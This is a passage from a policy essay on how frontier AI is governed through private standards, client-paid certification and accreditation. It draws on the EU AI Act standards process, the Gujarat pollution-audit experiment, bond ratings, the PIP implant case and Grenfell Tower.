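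Under the emergency measures, six of the most delayed drafts went to a small group of experts already active in the committee. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry goes well, the organisations will skip the final vote and hold comments for the next version. Even so, some drafts will miss the end of 2026. The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, was originally due in February 2025 but reached the enquiry in May 2026, and its catalogue entry lists publication for May 2027. The entry for the cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, lists January 2027.

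Legislators responded by postponing some of the Act's rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason for amending the Act. The rules for listed high-risk uses, which would have applied from August 2026, now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028. There is no evidence that anyone in JTC 21 deliberately delayed the work. But any industry can now see that slow work in a private committee can help to postpone a public law, so a participant who dislikes a law could help delay it without winning any argument about its content.

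None of this yet applies to frontier models as such. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which can't create a presumption of conformity.

### Two court judgments

If following a private standard counts as obeying the law, the standard may itself be law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that it could interpret a harmonized European standard because such a standard forms part of EU law once it is cited in the Official Journal. The Court stressed that the Commission initiates, monitors and approves these standards, even though a private body writes them. The case concerned a youth center in Dublin that James Elliott Construction had built on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the rock contained a mineral that swells. The contract relied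 on an Irish standard that put a harmonized European standard into effect.

The second case began when two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonized standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission, holding that there is an overriding public interest in letting people see these standards because they form part of EU law. The Court did not abolish copyright in standards, and EN 18286 is still on sale. But the judgment threatens the income from selling any standard that becomes legally important.

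The Commission reads both judgments narrowly. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it accepts that it must monitor the process and disclose cited standards, but argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect and may stay confidential. This reading of the case law is plausible, but it gives the public a right to the text only after the committee has made its choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained that outsiders couldn't find out which companies the experts worked for. The Commission replied that it couldn't either, because the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

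### Are private standards better informed and faster?

Mueller and Yoo make the most careful case for relying on private standards. They claim only that the approach beats realistic alternatives, chiefly government regulation. People who build AI systems see new failures first, and governments struggle to hire them when a new PhD can earn up to $800,000 a year in industry. Agencies must also complete consultations and impact analyses that can take years. The first draft of the EU's AI Act assumed that each system would serve a particular use, and legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared.

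The argument about expertise is strong, but the argument about speed does badly in the one large test that AI has provided. The EU took a little over three years to turn the proposed AI Act into a published law of 113 articles, and almost three and a half years to get from the Commission's request for standards to a single cited standard. Defenders of private standards can fairly reply that JTC 21 was translating a law on a government's terms, and that a freer committee would move faster. But developers are also free to ignore a private standard that doesn't have to satisfy a law.

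The history Mueller and Yoo describe supports a narrower conclusion. In the 1980s ISO, backed by many governments, planned an elaborate set of networking standards. Those standards lost to the protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers who wanted to see working software before they approved anything. ISO, whose committees now write AI standards, was therefore the slower body in the best example of fast private standard setting. The engineers could also easily test whether a network carried data. Nobody can test as quickly whether a safeguard would stop a determined person from using a model to make a weapon.

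The main objection is that private committees make political choices, and that those who can afford to attend make most of them. Mueller and Yoo concede much of this. Large companies employ full-time standards specialists who can respond to every proposal and submit many of their own. These companies can also use their technical knowledge to favor designs that suit them without other participants noticing. Defenders reply that lobbyists dominate ordinary rulemaking too, and that chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers have conflicting interests. Their interests do conflict on many questions, but they may all want cheaper safety requirements.

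The evidence on who attends is poor. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, but says it holds no official statistics. The questionnaire can't show who wrote the text or had time to attend every meeting. "Independents" may also include consultants with industry clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants those clients' names made public.

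The EU does pay some groups to attend. On average it gives the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, for standards work on all subjects. The funding seems to have led to real participation. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, ETUC leads the committee's work on inclusiveness, and a separate EU-funded body for small businesses chairs the group that wrote EN 18286. But about 20 of the international committee's AI standards are meant to feed into European ones, and these groups have no right to join ISO and IEC committees. Hennessy and Mügge quote an official report saying some of those committees have turned away ETUC and the small-business body.

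Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders, so that civil society could block a decision that industry liked. I expect this would make standards more legitimate but even slower to develop.

### The Commission's control over standards bodies

The Commission has several ways to influence private standard setters, which Hennessy and Mügge sort by how coercive they are. The EU can withdraw a body's legal recognition, change its voting rules, cut its funding or refuse to cite its standards. It can also persuade, by sending officials to meetings and framing the request.

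The Commission has used many of these tools. In 2022 it complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing everyone else. The EU then changed the law so that only national standards bodies decide on standards the Commission has requested, and the Commission gave ETSI a secondary role in the AI work. ETSI's income from the Commission and its European partners fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023, though nobody has publicly explained why.

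The Commission has followed JTC 21's work unusually closely. Seven of its officials are registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. Independent consultants normally assess finished standards, but for AI the Commission has decided to use its own staff. This should catch mistakes earlier, since officials can warn a working group before it finishes an unusable draft. It also removes an outside check, because officials may later judge a draft they advised on. If JTC 21 delivers a deficient standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, although it told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans to do so.

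Hennessy and Mügge call the October 2025 emergency measures unprecedented. They argue that the Commission went well beyond its formal role if it pressed for the measures, but they don't establish that it pressed for them. Their ten interviews were off the record, so other researchers can't easily check them. Still, a committee that suspends its normal procedure to meet a government's timetable is less independent than its legal form suggests. Under this arrangement, industry can influence the working groups and governments can influence the levels above them.

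### When developers write the requirements

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when a law uses general words such as "accuracy" and no standard defines them, each provider has to decide what they mean. The provider records its interpretation in its compliance documents. When something goes wrong, courts and regulators turn to those documents because they have little else, so the provider's interpretation gradually becomes the standard.

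The essay's example from American employment law is persuasive. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discriminatory hiring, and federal guidelines from 1978 explain how to test for it, but those guidelines were designed for paper-and-pencil tests. Employers who use AI hiring tools have to work out for themselves how to test them. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports the essay's argument less well. The tax authority's risk-scoring algorithm helped it to wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of fraud, and the essay blames the lack of any published limit on errors. But the Dutch privacy regulator later fined the authority under existing law, so the regulator did have rules to judge the system against, though a standard might have provided an earlier warning.

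A useful test from Just Security is whether a regulator can use a rule to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. Frontier AI frameworks, which developers write for themselves, mostly fail this test.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add stronger safeguards once a model gives "significant" help to someone making a biological weapon. A certifier can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and turned on the safeguards. These checks are useful because companies do break their promises, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that deceive the public about them. But the certifier has no outside basis for saying that the developer set the threshold for "significant" too high, and if the developer raises it, the certifier will check the model against the new threshold.

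Certification could even make the frameworks worse. A developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards can hardly fail to meet its framework, unlike one that commits to a particular test and a numerical limit. If customers or regulators reward the certificate without reading the framework, developers will learn to write vague ones. The Commission's checklist for harmonized standards guards against this because it calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce, but few promises in a frontier framework would meet those criteria.

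One remedy is for an outside body to specify what a framework must contain. The EU's code of practice does some of this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains, for example, that developers who follow the code must say in their frameworks who oversees, owns, monitors and provides assurance about each serious risk. A certifier could then check the framework against a text the developer didn't write. But this requirement doesn't limit how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could meet it while setting a dangerously high threshold.

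The certifier could instead judge whether the threshold itself is adequate. It would then be setting part of the standard as well as checking compliance, possibly for a client that can hire another certifier next year.

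## Certification: who checks the developer and who pays

Under the client-pays model, a company chooses and pays its own certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Nearly all certification works this way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every third-party audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

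A rough calculation shows when a certifier has a financial incentive to file a false report. Let *V* be the profit it expects from keeping a client, and *p* the extra chance that the client leaves after an unfavorable report. Let *q* be the chance that someone discovers a false report, and *L* what the certifier then loses. A purely selfish certifier gains from a false report whenever *pV* is larger than *qL*. Suppose *V* is $2 million, *p* is 50%, *q* is 5% and *L* is $10 million. An honest unfavorable report then costs the certifier an average of $1 million, compared with $500,000 for a false favorable one. If *q* rises to 20%, the false report costs $2 million on average, so the certifier does better by reporting honestly.

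Real certifiers are rarely this calculating, and few need to lie outright, because they can accept a narrow scope or decide a close question in the client's favor. Duflo and colleagues cite research arguing that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The incentives also look worse for frontier AI than for most industries. With only a few developers, each is worth a lot to a certifier, and a false report about the risk of a rare disaster may go undiscovered for years.

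### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the client-pays model comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements, because plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost an estimated 40,000.

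Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something else at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the existing system and chose 233 at random for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
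- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. For airborne particles, auditors at those plants had reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, and had placed 73% just below it. The repeat checks put 59% of readings above the limit. The estimates for all pollutants together show how much the new system changed:

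| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the new one, so honest firms volunteering for the experiment can't explain the drop.

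Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

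The regulator's habits probably explain that pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was under 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. This is the clearest evidence available that good certification needs to be backed by enforcement.

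The experiment tested a package, so it can't show how much random assignment or repeat checks would achieve without the other. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped by themselves, but the researchers didn't randomize them. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually collude with the people repeating their readings. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

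Frontier AI test results are harder to reproduce than chimney readings. Two competent teams can get quite different results from the same model, depending on the prompts and tools they give it and how long they try, so a repeat check would pick up innocent disagreement as well as dishonesty. Random assignment also works best with many clients. If three capable auditors served five developers, each auditor would soon meet the same developer again and might prefer to stay on good terms. But with so few audits, a government could afford to repeat part of every one.

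### Emissions tests and bond ratings

Car owners in New York can choose which licensed garage tests their emissions. The state fixes the price, so garages have to compete in other ways, and customers mostly want a pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. For each extra rival within 0.2 miles, a garage's pass rate was about 0.07 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to passing roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first nearby rival had about three times that effect.

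The effect of competition remained after controlling for model, age, mileage and neighborhood, which makes it less likely that garages in busy areas simply see cleaner cars. Facilities that tested only their own company's or agency's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when other test facilities were nearby. The effect nearly disappeared for cars from model year 2001 onward. Mechanics can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes, and stricter rules for the newer cars made this harder to get away with. Competition did little harm where the test was hard to manipulate, which is a good reason to spend money on better AI evaluations, whoever pays the certifier.

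These findings cast doubt on the idea that competition among private certifiers will raise standards. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals that rely partly on such competition. Competition tends to improve whatever the buyer cares about, and the buyer here is the developer. Unlike a motorist, an AI developer may want a certificate that customers and insurers believe. It might then pay extra for a strict certifier, but only if those customers can tell a strict certifier from a lenient one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor with an obvious interest in the matter, warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. The prices in Gujarat suggest that this danger is real.

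The New York data don't cover certifiers with only a few clients and may understate the problem for AI. A garage that fails a car risks one customer's repair business, whereas a certifier that fails a frontier developer might risk a fifth of its income.

Bond ratings come closer, because a few agencies rate the debt of large and powerful companies. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares how the two agencies rated the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the interest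 rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more non-public information. Agencies that switched to charging issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to agencies paid by investors, and Bonsall interprets their higher ratings as better informed. An agency could both learn more about all its clients and favor the lucrative ones. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but doubts that banning issuer payment would by itself make ratings accurate.

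This dispute matters for AI because developers hold even more private information than bond issuers do. Researchers can study the dispute in bond ratings because companies default often enough to show which ratings were right. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so an AI certifier could gradually become more lenient without leaving such clear evidence.

### How outside assessment works in late 2026

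Most outsiders who test a frontier model use the same product as any customer. They can publish what they like, but they can't inspect the model's training or test versions the company uses only internally. Some evaluators get deeper access, usually through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence when such an assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, the nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR said this was not true of its other reports.

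Refusing fees only partly solves this problem. An evaluator funded by donations still needs the developer's permission to see a model before release, and the developer can refuse access the next time. Some people may also distrust the evaluator because they distrust its donors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement whose donors have funded much AI safety research.

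Governments test models too. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, made agreements with several developers for access to models before release, according to the consultancy EY. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, according to Newsday (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups were still asking the White House in September to publish the framework for these reviews. Government testers don't need the developers' fees, but outsiders can hardly judge their independence while the rules are secret.

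Under Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models that could pose systemic risks are to give external evaluators free access (Fortune, 2026). This removes one cost of independent testing, but someone still has to pay the evaluators' salaries.

The newest American arrangement is an accord that the White House and several large AI companies announced on September 29, 2026. The developers agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026), who runs an assessment firm that would benefit from stricter qualifications, correctly points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different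 quality.

Much of this activity is testing, not certification, because the developer still decides whether the result is acceptable. A long list of outside testers in its report therefore shows much less than a certificate of compliance with a fixed standard would.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an AI audit need to know how much the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the developer is, so a dangerous developer could have a high-level audit.

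| Level | Evidence behind the audit | What it can establish | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
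| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, with evidence from the full range of relevant systems and processes | Stronger conclusions about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That no materially significant deception took place | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer says that it tests whether each model could help someone make biological weapons before letting its own staff use the model. An AAL-1 auditor could test the model the developer supplied and read the developer's results. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview staff and compare the test dates with internal records. Neither could be certain that the records were complete. To rule out a hidden model, an auditor would need a reliable account of what the company's computers had been doing, and nobody can yet produce one without exposing a lot of secrets.

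Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI generally. That seems realistic, but it makes the recommended baseline depend heavily on the developer's honesty. A regulator would be seriously mistaken to treat an AAL-1 audit as proof of safety. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI systems, including METR and UL Solutions, and might gain from more auditing. Their frankness about what auditors can't yet do makes the proposal more credible.

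An audit's findings can also go out of date quickly, because a developer may change a model, its safeguards or the software around it within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with automated monitoring of the system and extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents.

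The assurance levels don't solve the payment problem, so a good certificate would have to state the level and who chose and paid the auditor.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the usual remedies changes a different part of the calculation at the start of this section:

| Remedy | Effect on the certifier's incentives | Main weakness with few developers |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Lowers *p*, because the client can't dismiss the certifier | The same certifier and developer soon meet again |
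| Pooled fees | Lowers *p*, because pay doesn't come from the client directly | A large contributor can threaten to leave the pool |
| Rotation | Lowers *V*, because the relationship has to end | Each new certifier must learn a complicated company |
| Repeat checks | Raises *q* | A second team needs the same access and comparable tests |
| Ban on selling advice | Lowers *V* and stops certifiers judging their own work | The same few experts may be needed for both jobs |
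| Liability | Raises *L* | A catastrophe could cost more than the certifier owns |

Rotation alone may not be enough. In Gujarat, auditors misreported more than a quarter of their readings while the three-year limit was in force. A firm that must leave one plant still wants other plants to hire it, and a reputation for leniency helps. The threat of losing a license (a large *L*) didn't help much either, because the regulator thought the audits were useless and barely reviewed them, which left *q* close to zero.

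Repeat checks deserve more attention in AI policy. A second team could rerun a sample of the most important tests, or review the same records and interview different staff. The second team would have to report to someone other than the developer, and the first team shouldn't know in advance which parts will be repeated. This would be expensive per audit, but would cost little compared with what frontier developers spend on training.

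Banning certifiers from selling advice to the developers they assess would address a conflict of interest that other payment reforms can miss. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. Even if the firm were assigned to the developer and paid from a pool, it would find it embarrassing to fail its own design. American law already restricts which other services a financial auditor may sell to a company it audits. A similar rule for AI would force some evaluators to choose between helping developers write their frameworks and certifying them, which could be a real loss while experts are scarce.

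AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their assessments of risk. Developers would presumably still look for a cheap insurer, but an insurer that ignored danger would have to pay the resulting claims. This should work reasonably well for frequent, moderate losses. It looks much weaker for a disaster that would bankrupt the insurer, which can lose no more than its capital however large the public's losses are. Insurers also learn from past claims, and there are hardly any for the gravest AI risks.

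### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The day before the White House accord, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, published *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which combines several of these remedies. It proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks and assign one to each audit, so a developer couldn't pick a friendly one. Developers who opted in would pay fees to finance the system.

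Part of the argument for using private auditors is legal. The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One, *Loper Bright*, ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Another, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. The Federation reasons that if agencies can no longer be neutral technical experts, they can at least oversee private auditors who are.

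Under the client-pays model, a developer that disliked its last auditor can hire a different one for its next release. Under the clearinghouse, it has to accept the next auditor assigned. The auditor's future work then depends on the clearinghouse instead of the developer, which removes most of the auditor's reason to be lenient. New auditing firms would also find it easier to enter the market, because they wouldn't have to persuade a famous developer to hire them.

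The scheme's weak point is that it is opt-in, so a developer that can't dismiss its auditor could still leave. If five developers contributed equally, one departure would cost the pool 20% of its income, which would give the clearinghouse a reason to keep them happy. The Office of Thrift Supervision faced this incentive when it depended on fees from banks. Without outside pressure, the developers most in need of an audit would also be the least likely to join. Congress could make participation compulsory, or large customers and insurers could refuse to deal with developers outside the scheme.

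The government could also put pressure on the clearinghouse. A president who could fire its head might have a hostile auditor assigned to a company that had offended the White House and a lenient one assigned to an ally. A published lottery among qualified auditors would make this harder. Tech Policy Press published a related proposal for a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society. The president would have less influence over a nonprofit, but the nonprofit would still need to keep its contributors. According to the proposal, competitors who pool money can also run into antitrust law, which is another reason to keep them from managing the fund themselves.

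Duflo and colleagues tested more than assignment and pooled fees. To get results like those in Gujarat, the clearinghouse would also have to spend some of its money on repeat checks and stop giving work to auditors who did badly. It would need to secure access to developers' systems and records too, because an impartially assigned auditor who sees only what the developer chooses to show is still doing AAL-1 work.

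### What outside assignment could cost

Developers can reasonably object that very few people know how to test a frontier model well, and that a lottery might send them the second-best team, or one that specializes in cyberattacks when the main worry is biology. Duflo and colleagues accept a version of this point and suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs a long time to learn about a client. A clearinghouse could also draw lots only among teams with the right specialty, although for some subjects there might be only one such team.

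Access may suffer as well, because staff talk more openly to people they know, and a developer will worry about showing its most valuable secrets to a stranger who may audit a competitor next month. Bonsall's results suggest that this loss of access can be large enough to matter, because raters apparently learned useful things once issuers became their clients. A legal right to documents would help, but a company's lawyers might still obey the law while answering each question as narrowly as possible, and the engineer who knows about the problem might never be asked.

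The reply is a stronger argument against replacing all the evaluators that developers now choose than against adding one they don't choose. A developer could keep its current evaluators for the long cooperative work of finding problems, while an assigned auditor repeated a sample of their tests, inspected the original records and reported directly to a regulator. The current evaluators would keep their access and expertise, but they would know that someone they couldn't predict might check their work. The developer could object to a particular auditor on security grounds, provided that someone else ruled on the objection. This arrangement would cost more than a single audit. It would also need a second group of competent people, who may be harder to find at present than the funding.

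## Accreditation: who checks the certifiers

Choosing auditors by lottery works only if someone has already decided which auditors are qualified. Accreditors make that decision, and their mistakes can affect more certificates than a certifier's. If an accreditor approves 20 certifiers with 50 clients each, careless accreditation puts 1,000 certificates in doubt.

### What accreditors examine

An accreditor approves a certifier for a particular scope, such as testing how long doors withstand fire. Its assessors read the certifier's procedures, visit its offices and go through files from past jobs. They check whether the staff know the subject and whether the methods would lead two different auditors to the same conclusion. They also look for conflicts of interest. For example, a manager who earns a bonus for keeping a client should have no say in whether that client gets a certificate.

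A certifier's files can look good even when its audits were done badly, so the assessors also watch its auditors at work during client visits. Accreditors call this a witnessed audit. It is a good test of whether auditors can do the job, but it reveals little about whether they do it when unobserved. The auditors in Gujarat who filed false pollution readings, for example, would presumably have measured carefully if an official had been watching.

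Testing laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an organizer sends many laboratories identical samples and compares their answers. This is probably the strongest tool accreditors have, but it needs a sample with a known answer, so that the organizer can tell which laboratories are wrong.

### The European rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) set common rules for accreditors because some member states had been stricter than others. Each state appoints a single national accreditation body, which acts with public authority even if it is legally a private company. The body may charge fees, but it may not aim for a profit, sell certification or consultancy, or own shares in a certifier. The people who assess a certifier may not also decide whether to accredit it.

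European Accreditation's *Directory of European legislations and EU schemes* (2025) explains that some EU laws require certifiers to be accredited and others leave it voluntary, though a national regulator can still insist on it. A government may also evaluate certifiers itself, but then it has to send its evidence to the European Commission and the other member states.

The regulation forbids accreditors from competing with certifiers, because they would then be judging their own rivals. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, as *Chapter II Accreditation* of the British version shows. EU accreditors also may not compete with those of other member states. A certifier normally has to apply in its own country, and can apply abroad only if its country has no accreditor, or if the national accreditor doesn't cover the subject or hasn't passed peer review in it.

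The second ban exists because, according to the regulation, competition could commercialize accreditation, "the last level of control" in the chain. Suppose two accreditors compete for a certifier's fees. The certifier wants approval quickly and cheaply, so it has little reason to choose the one that sends more assessors and asks harder questions. The garages in New York faced the same pressure from motorists, but somebody could inspect the garages. Few people would notice if an accreditor became lenient, because its work is two steps away from any product.

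A monopoly also has faults, because certifiers can't leave an accreditor that is slow or out of date, and the accreditor loses no business by being complacent. Orgalime's *Cross border European accreditation in practice*, a position paper from the European engineering industry, strongly supports the ban on competition but criticises the cross-border rules as too strict. The United States allows several accreditors to compete.

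Certifiers also fund the monopoly accreditor that judges them, because the regulation expects accreditation to pay for itself in principle. This improves on the client-pays model because certifiers can't threaten to move to another accreditor, but an accreditor that expels a large certifier still loses that certifier's fees.

Somebody also has to check the accreditors. In Europe they mostly review each other, through a system run by the association European Accreditation. Laffont's warning that bodies that supervise each other may trade favors applies here. The EU requires the association to publish the results of the reviews and governments to monitor their own accreditors. This should limit the trading of favors without ruling it out.

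### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants around the world. EU law required it to get approval from a notified body, a certifier that a member state has designated to assess products. In 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, which approved PIP's quality system and later examined a design file. The file described implants filled with medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone.

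TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never looked at PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, between 300,000 and 400,000 women had received them.

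One German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although it had to act if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. In 2021, however, an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

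The German authority that designated TÜV Rheinland was doing an accreditor's job. If its assessors had joined one of the eight visits, they might have seen competent auditors following the usual procedure, which assumed that the client was honest. Accreditation can make certifiers follow a method, but it won't help much if the method is bad. A good accreditor would have asked how the method could catch a manufacturer that lied, but neither the law nor TÜV Rheinland's clients gave an accreditor much reason to ask.

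The EU changed how notified bodies inspect manufacturers and how they are themselves supervised. In September 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years, test samples and compare the amount of raw material a factory bought with the amount it used. A new regulation brought experts from the Commission and other countries into the assessment of notified bodies, so a national authority could no longer approve a local certifier without outside review. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced visits compulsory at least once every five years and required every notified body to apply again under stricter rules.

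Stricter accreditation meant that fewer certifiers qualified and manufacturers waited a long time for appointments. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028, partly because hospitals might otherwise have lost products they needed. Tougher entry requirements for AI certifiers would have a similar effect at first, because AI has fewer certifiers to begin with.

### Grenfell Tower

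On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, an apartment block in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible panels and insulation. The public inquiry under Martin Moore-Bick published its final report in September 2024.

The inquiry found that Arconic, which made the panels, had known for years that they burned dangerously when folded into the shape used at Grenfell, and hid this. The British Board of Agrément, a private certifier of construction products, issued a certificate containing statements about the panels that Arconic knew were misleading. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, used fire-resistant boards to pass a large fire test in 2014, then did not mention them in its marketing. The inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, the private laboratory that ran the test, was complicit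 in this.

The manufacturers' dishonesty succeeded partly because the certifiers were weak. The inquiry concluded that the Board of Agrément had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and investigating their products rigorously. It also found that the Building Research Establishment had let commercial interests affect its work.

Both organizations had accreditation from UKAS, Britain's national accreditor. According to the inquiry, UKAS's assessments lacked rigor, and it didn't properly explore the failings it found and relied too much on the candor and cooperation of the organizations it assessed. TÜV Rheinland had trusted PIP in much the same way, so each level of checking can repeat the mistake of the level below. UKAS had neither shareholders nor rivals, so Grenfell is good evidence that banning competition doesn't by itself make an accreditor demanding.

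#### Keeping certification outside the regulator

The inquiry proposed a single construction regulator that would also test products and issue certificates. It expected these certificates to become "pre-eminent in the market". Private certifiers could have continued, but a manufacturer with only a private certificate would have had to explain why it had avoided the public one.

The UK government's reply to the Grenfell Tower inquiry, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), accepted a single construction regulator but left certification outside it, because including it "would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator". According to Inside Housing's *Government to introduce new single construction regulator*, the concern was that the same body would test products and oversee whether the testing was good enough. If a certified product later burned, the regulator would have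 to investigate its own certificate.

That objection is sound, but manufacturers will still pay private certifiers, so the older conflict remains. The government could have avoided both conflicts by putting certification in a public body separate from the regulator, but that would have needed laboratories it doesn't have. Mills & Reeve's *Construction products regulatory reforms*, a law firm's summary of the later plans, lists a lack of public testing capacity among the problems the government wants to address.

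The government instead wants to supervise the certifiers more closely. They would need a license from the national regulator for construction products, which could punish those that broke a new statutory code. The proposals would also strengthen the role of UKAS, despite the inquiry's criticism. In the same reply, the government promised to require fire risk assessors to prove their competence to a UKAS-accredited certifier.

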